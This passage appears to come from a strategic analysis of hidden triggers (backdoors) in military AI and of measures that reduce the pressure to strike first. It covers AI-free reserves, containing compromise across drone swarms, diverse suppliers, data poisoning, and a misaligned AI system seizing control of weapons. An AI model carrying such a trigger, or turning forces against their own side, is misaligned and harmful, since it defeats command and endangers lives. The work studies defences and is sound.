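Governments publish nuclear doctrines partly to frighten their rivals, and Russia's openly includes keeping adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles of deterrence. The 2024 revision also widened the conditions for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The earlier version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", while the new one requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, treats the change as an attempt to intimidate NATO countries that support Ukraine, and sees no increased danger of nuclear use in the war there.

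Russia's later conduct fits this reading. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed long-range bombers at several Russian air bases. Russia could have argued that the attack affected military infrastructure needed for a nuclear response, yet it did not use nuclear weapons. But this is only one case, and the rest of Russia's arsenal was intact. Losing contact with the whole missile force would be much more alarming than losing some bombers.

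The United States has also found a rival's preparations for conflict inside its own networks without treating them as grounds for early use. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, hackers sponsored by China broke into critical American infrastructure in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon and gained the means to disrupt mobilisation in a future conflict. The U.S. government exposed the campaign and worked to remove the intruders. However, the two countries were not in a crisis at the time, and the known targets were not nuclear command systems.

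A doctrine can understate or exaggerate a state's readiness to use nuclear weapons. China has reason to promise restraint regardless of what it would do in a war, and the U.S. Department of Defense believes that Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear forces to deter conventional intervention also. North Korea has reason to threaten an automatic strike, because the threat can discourage an attack on Kim even if he has never given anyone the authority to launch one. The Institute for the Study of War considers it unclear whether he would delegate that authority in practice, given how much he values absolute control.

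Equipment and training are better evidence than official statements because they cost money and are harder to fake. China's satellites, loaded silos and rapid-launch exercise suggest that it wants the option of launching on warning, even if its white papers don't mention it. This evidence does not show that China's leaders would use that option if they doubted the satellites.

A threat can affect a crisis even if it is a bluff. A trigger holder that believed North Korea's law might leave North Korea's command system alone, even if disabling it would win a conventional battle. But if war already seemed certain, the same belief could lead the holder to destroy the launchers and their commanders together, before anyone could carry out the automatic strike.

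## Postures and designs that reduce the pressure

A government that suspects a hidden trigger in its AI forces has less reason to use them early if it can still retaliate after the rival activates the trigger. Most of the promising measures therefore protect the forces' ability to fight later. Others lower the chance of war, reduce the gain from striking first or give leaders more time to decide. Nobody has publicly tried any of these measures against a trigger in AI forces, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on long practice with nuclear weapons.

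### A reserve that needs no AI

The simplest measure is to keep some weapons that crews can use to retaliate without any AI model in the chain, and to have those crews practise with voice radio and printed codes. This reserve can be much weaker than the main force. In the earlier example, a state that suspected a disabling trigger and put the chance of war at 70% did better by striking than by waiting. Waiting would become the better choice if a reserve cut the state's loss from 100 to 91 when the main force failed, even though a working main force would have cut it to 80.

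A reserve ties up money and skilled people in equipment that the armed forces might otherwise retire. It can also fail through an unnoticed dependence. A missile with no AI inside may still rely on a model that orders its spare parts, chooses its targets or sorts the data its crew uses to detect that a war has begun. Navigation is another weak point. Schneider points out that weapons guided only by on-board equipment are less exposed to outside interference, though they may lose some precision.

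States that trust their ability to retaliate may keep such equipment anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that these states have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI and may stay with older analogue methods for early warning and response. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. If this is right, the states that most need a reserve without AI are the least likely to keep one, but there is little evidence on this yet.

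The strongest objection is that a reserve without AI would be too slow. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That was more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon's Project Maven says it has since reached 5,000 targets in a day. An air force that went back to picking targets by hand could lose a conventional war against a rival working at that pace before its reserve made much difference.

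Nuclear retaliation depends less on speed, because a missile that would arrive a day late can still deter an attack. The reserve therefore helps conventional forces least. For them, a government might do better to spend the money on shelters, spare runways and dispersed ammunition, which stay useful however fast the enemy chooses targets.

### Three safeguards from nuclear command

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, is about how armed forces could keep one hack, coup or misaligned AI system from taking over most of their weapons. Torges identifies three types of safeguard that nuclear states have developed. He was not writing about early use, so the last column of the table is an inference from his definitions.

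| Safeguard | What it requires | Effect when a state suspects a hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Forces act only on genuine orders, which they authenticate cryptographically | Blocks forged orders, but not a trigger in the model that carries out a genuine one |
| Containment | No one node reaches too much of the force, and no single flaw runs through all of it | Limits how much of the force one trigger can disable or turn |
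| Soundness of command | More than one party must commit the force, or subordinates may refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality | Leaves the trigger in place, but may stop a frightened leader from striking |

Of these, integrity helps least against a trigger that arrives through a sensor. An air-defence battery can check that an order to protect an airfield came from headquarters, but it cannot authenticate an enemy aircraft's radar reflection, which may carry the pattern that makes the model classify the aircraft as friendly.

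Containing a compromise matters more as machines take over the middle of the chain of command. Torges writes that one crewed aircraft may now direct a handful of drones. The next step is a lead drone that takes an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and plans the movements of the whole swarm. If one lead drone controls 1,000 others, a trigger that turns it against its own side could turn all of them. If ten lead drones control 100 each, the same trigger in one would leave 900 drones to deal with the other 100.

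The ten groups would coordinate less well than a single swarm, and an enemy could exploit the gaps between them. Dividing the swarm would also be worthless if all ten nodes ran the same compromised model or took their maps from one server. Engineers would need to trace what the nodes share, as well as count the drones each one commands.

Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both keep the force under their control. Soundness limits the commander's own power, and Torges observes that the commander typically has to agree to it. There are also reasonable military objections to requiring a second signature, since it takes time and an enemy could block a legitimate order by killing the second signer.

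This resistance is unfortunate because soundness is the only one of the three that directly affects a leader's decision to strike. Human forces have an informal version of soundness. Torges notes that officers can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. In a fully automated force, an order to preempt would reach the weapons without passing through anyone who might object.

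Leaders might accept a narrower rule that requires a second person's consent only for nuclear use before an enemy warhead has landed. The leader could still order retaliation alone, so the rule would not hinder the response that deterrence depends on most. It would fail if the second person owed their job to the leader, or had read the same alarming intelligence report and was just as frightened.

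### Several suppliers, and more ways in

Using different models in different parts of the force helps contain a compromise. Schneider expects that if platforms vary, an attacker will need a separate exploit and separate access for each, which is slow and expensive. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) also warn, in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, that "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on shared models, removes the diversity of thought that helps people recognise what those models miss. If two models disagree, operators learn that something is wrong, though they still have to find out which model to believe.

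Each extra supplier also gives a saboteur another way in. Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on whether the models can stand in for one another. Suppose, as in the earlier radar example, that each model has a 10% chance of containing a trigger. If any one of three unrelated radar models can direct the defence, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. But if one model detects the missile, another routes the warning and a third aims the interceptor, a trigger in any of them may be enough to disable the defence. The chance of at least one trigger is then 27%, compared with 10% if a single model did all three jobs.

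A state should therefore vary the models that back each other up, but be wary of adding suppliers along a single chain. It should also check that the suppliers are independent, because two companies may train on the same public data, and a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a trigger. If there is a 1% chance that poisoned data has reached all three radar models, the chance of losing all three rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

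Using several different models also has drawbacks in peacetime. Schneider warns that variety may reduce efficiency or safety, and each additional model needs its own testing, security and crew training. A government with few engineers might be able to examine one model thoroughly but not three.

### Grounding a suspect system

In the earlier example of a turning trigger, being able to ground the force made the state more patient. A state can also ground a force partially. Air-defence crews could stop the model from firing by itself but still use it to track aircraft, or compare its tracks with the raw radar picture. These steps reduce the danger from a turning trigger without giving up the whole system.

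Engineers have to build in the ability to turn off drones beforehand. If one central switch can turn off every drone, a rival that finds it could use it to disable them all. A switch that somebody has to operate by hand at each site is safer but much slower.

A rival that holds the trigger may also get what it wants without using it. If a rumour of sabotage is enough to make a state shut down its air defences, the rival need only spread the rumour. It would be sensible for the state to shut down only part of the force at first, and to return those units to service after a fixed time unless engineers found a reason not to. The state would then have some working defences throughout, though some might be compromised.

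### Planning to ride out an attack

Launch on warning leaves leaders only minutes to decide, but Shanahan notes that they may have days or weeks in other scenarios. A government that plans to ride out an attack and then retaliate can wait for nuclear explosions on its territory, the one piece of evidence that a compromised sensor cannot fake.

Even slight suspicion about the sensors makes riding out an attack a better plan than launching on warning. Suppose a state would lose 95 in a war started by a mistaken launch. In a real attack, it would lose 96 by launching on warning and 98 by riding it out. Launching then makes sense only if the warning is at least 98% likely to be real. A state that expected to lose its entire arsenal by waiting, a loss of 100, would still need to be 96% sure. In the earlier warning example, leaders who fully trusted their sensors could be 99% sure, which meets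 both thresholds. A 1% chance that someone would fake an attack that night cut that to about 50%, far below either one.

Waiting also gives people time to notice a mistake. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a computerised warning of an American missile attack was false. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that he had only one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it, whereas a modern AI system might have shown him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. Under a plan to ride out an attack, an officer's misjudgement would not trigger an immediate launch.

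A state that plans to absorb a first strike before retaliating must accept losing whatever the strike destroys, possibly including its leaders. It needs weapons that would survive, such as missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, and AI may make these easier to find. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, this is unlikely to happen soon. To destroy mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country and hit them before they moved. Tracking submarines would require a great many sensors, and communication between them would be difficult underwater. A state with a few missiles at known bases lacks this protection, and its leaders would probably abandon the plan to wait once they believed that warheads were on the way.

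### Orders that permit only late retaliation

A state can combine riding out an attack with a cautious kind of pre-delegation. The best-known example is Britain, where each new prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, one of which is always at sea. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government and killed everyone with authority to give orders. The letter may reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, hold back, use their own judgement or place the submarine under an ally's command.

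This gets around a trigger that blocks orders, as Eisenhower's instructions did, but with much less pressure to act quickly. The submarine is hidden, so its commander loses little by spending days checking whether Britain still exists. One check is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. A saboteur who cut the naval link would also have to silence civilian radio and every other sign that Britain still exists.

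A long delay is especially useful if Acton is right that a cyberattack could at most pause a nuclear command system. Suppose the longest plausible pause is three days and the orders forbid retaliation until contact has been lost for a week. A cyberattack could not prevent retaliation, because the commander can act without London, and it could not cause a mistaken launch, because contact would return before the week ended.

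British submarines reportedly do not need a code from London to launch, so the country relies on its crews to obey the rules. The prime minister's letters of last resort to submarine commanders also have an unusual weakness as a deterrent, because they may contain an order not to retaliate and a rival cannot know whether they do. States without submarines would find the practice hard to copy, because a commander who expects his missile silo to be destroyed within the hour cannot wait a week before acting.

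### When silence is not enough

A broader rule would forbid a strike based only on lost contact or an unexplained failure. Officers would need separate evidence of an attack, such as explosions or missiles tracked by an unrelated sensor. One wargame team's orders to its commanders and North Korea's law are both close to the opposite of this rule.

An example suggests when the rule would do the most harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rival will attack tonight, and that half of such attacks would begin by disabling a radar. The radar also fails by accident on one night in 100. If it goes dark, the chance of an attack rises to about 34%, alarming but too low to justify a strike in any of the earlier examples with a disabling trigger. If three radars fail together, which happens by accident on only one night in 1,000, the chance is about 83%. A government with a large first-strike advantage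 would then have a reason to break the rule. A government that expected a ruinous war would not, because it would need to be about 96% sure. The rule is therefore easier to defend for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones.

AI may help a state keep the rule by identifying the causes of failures sooner. Agahi suggests AI could look for unusual sensor readings that point to faulty equipment, or compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This would help only if the diagnostic model were sound, so the model should not come from the supplier of the sensor software it checks.

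The rule could also fail by encouraging a rival to attack command systems that it thinks it can disable without punishment. A government might reduce this risk by binding its officers to the rule in secret and leaving its public doctrine vague. But a secret rule would not reassure a rival who fears that a radar fault will start a war.

### Reviews and exercises before a crisis

Most of these measures depend on knowing where the AI is. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, called for independent fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. These are comprehensive, periodic checks on how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

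Earlier reviewers may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement stays central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Williams thinks AI may have undermined all three assumptions. She also notes that developers of advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review team would need people from both groups.

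A clean result is also more reassuring in a calm year, as in the earlier testing example, though each update makes the findings less reliable. The finished report would show a spy where the flaws are, and it might be the kind of alarming analysis that Carter worried about. Reviewers could reduce that danger by reporting both the flaws they found and the forces that would still work. The reviews, as Williams defines them, concentrate on preventing wrongful use, so a state worried about disabling triggers would have to widen them to cover whether its weapons would work when ordered.

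Exercises in which AI forces fail would test this more directly. The most useful would include a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers, because people tend to miss such errors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse, because they missed events it did not point out and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The same kind of overconfidence contributed to American Patriot missile crews hitting friendly aircraft in 2003.

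Such exercises would teach crews to notice failures and show commanders how well the reserve performs. Commanders who had seen the reserve work would be less likely to believe they had to use their main force immediately. Exercises should sometimes end without a repair, so that commanders do not count on one, as some wargame players did.

Exercises that stage AI failures take training time and may show a watching rival how the forces cope without AI. If the state also practises dispersing its aircraft, the rival may think it is preparing for war, so it would be wise to hold the exercises outside a crisis and announce them. Too many staged failures could also make crews distrust a model that works. They might then switch it off at the first odd reading, which would give the trigger holder the result it wanted.

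### Telling the rival

Two governments could also lower the chance of war by explaining accidents to each other. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a communication channel. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, although China's one-page statement gave few details.

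In November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to share methods for testing models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that, as of 17 November, public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems.

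A message disowning an attack would probably work best after a visible accident. If a turning trigger or an ordinary fault made a Chinese air-defence battery fire on an American aircraft, both sides would already know about the shot. China might prevent a reprisal by quickly saying that nobody had ordered it and then taking the battery out of service. The Americans would still have to consider whether the message was a lie to cover a deliberate attack, so shutting down the battery would be more convincing than the message.

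Reporting a suspected trigger is much harder, because the state would be telling its most likely attacker that its defences might fail. If that rival had planted the trigger, it would learn that the search had begun and that it might soon lose its access. Otherwise, it would learn of a weakness it could exploit. The state could perhaps say only that its air defences were under manual control and that aircraft should keep well away from the border. This would reduce the chance of an accident without naming a flaw, though a capable intelligence service might still guess that one existed.

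*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. Under it, governments would share information about military systems that rely on machine learning. If they reported faults regularly, a single report during a crisis would reveal less. They could also pledge not to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but they could not verify these pledges, because hidden triggers are designed to escape inspection and spying on a network looks much like preparing to disable it.

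### Whether calm invites sabotage

A state that plans to wait, retaliate late and ignore silent failures may look safe to target. A rival that expected no violent response would have less reason not to plant triggers, and each one could cause an accident or a scare. Threats like North Korea's presumably protect some command systems.

A reserve that works without AI can keep the state calm, and it also reduces what the rival gains from a trigger. In the earlier example, the trigger would save the rival 20 in a war, and a rival that expected to lose the trigger by waiting would strike if it put the chance of war above 50%. If the reserve halves the saving to 10, the threshold rises to 50/80, or about 63%. The reserve makes both governments more patient. A threat to launch at the first sign of tampering may deter the rival from planting a trigger, but it leaves both in greater danger if deterrence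 fails.

The objection is largely right for a state that has no reserve and can only promise restraint. Such a state can still punish sabotage without launching anything, for example by exposing the operation, expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions once it has evidence of who was responsible. But the rival may readily accept those penalties in exchange for switching off an enemy's air defences, especially if it expects to win the war before they take effect.
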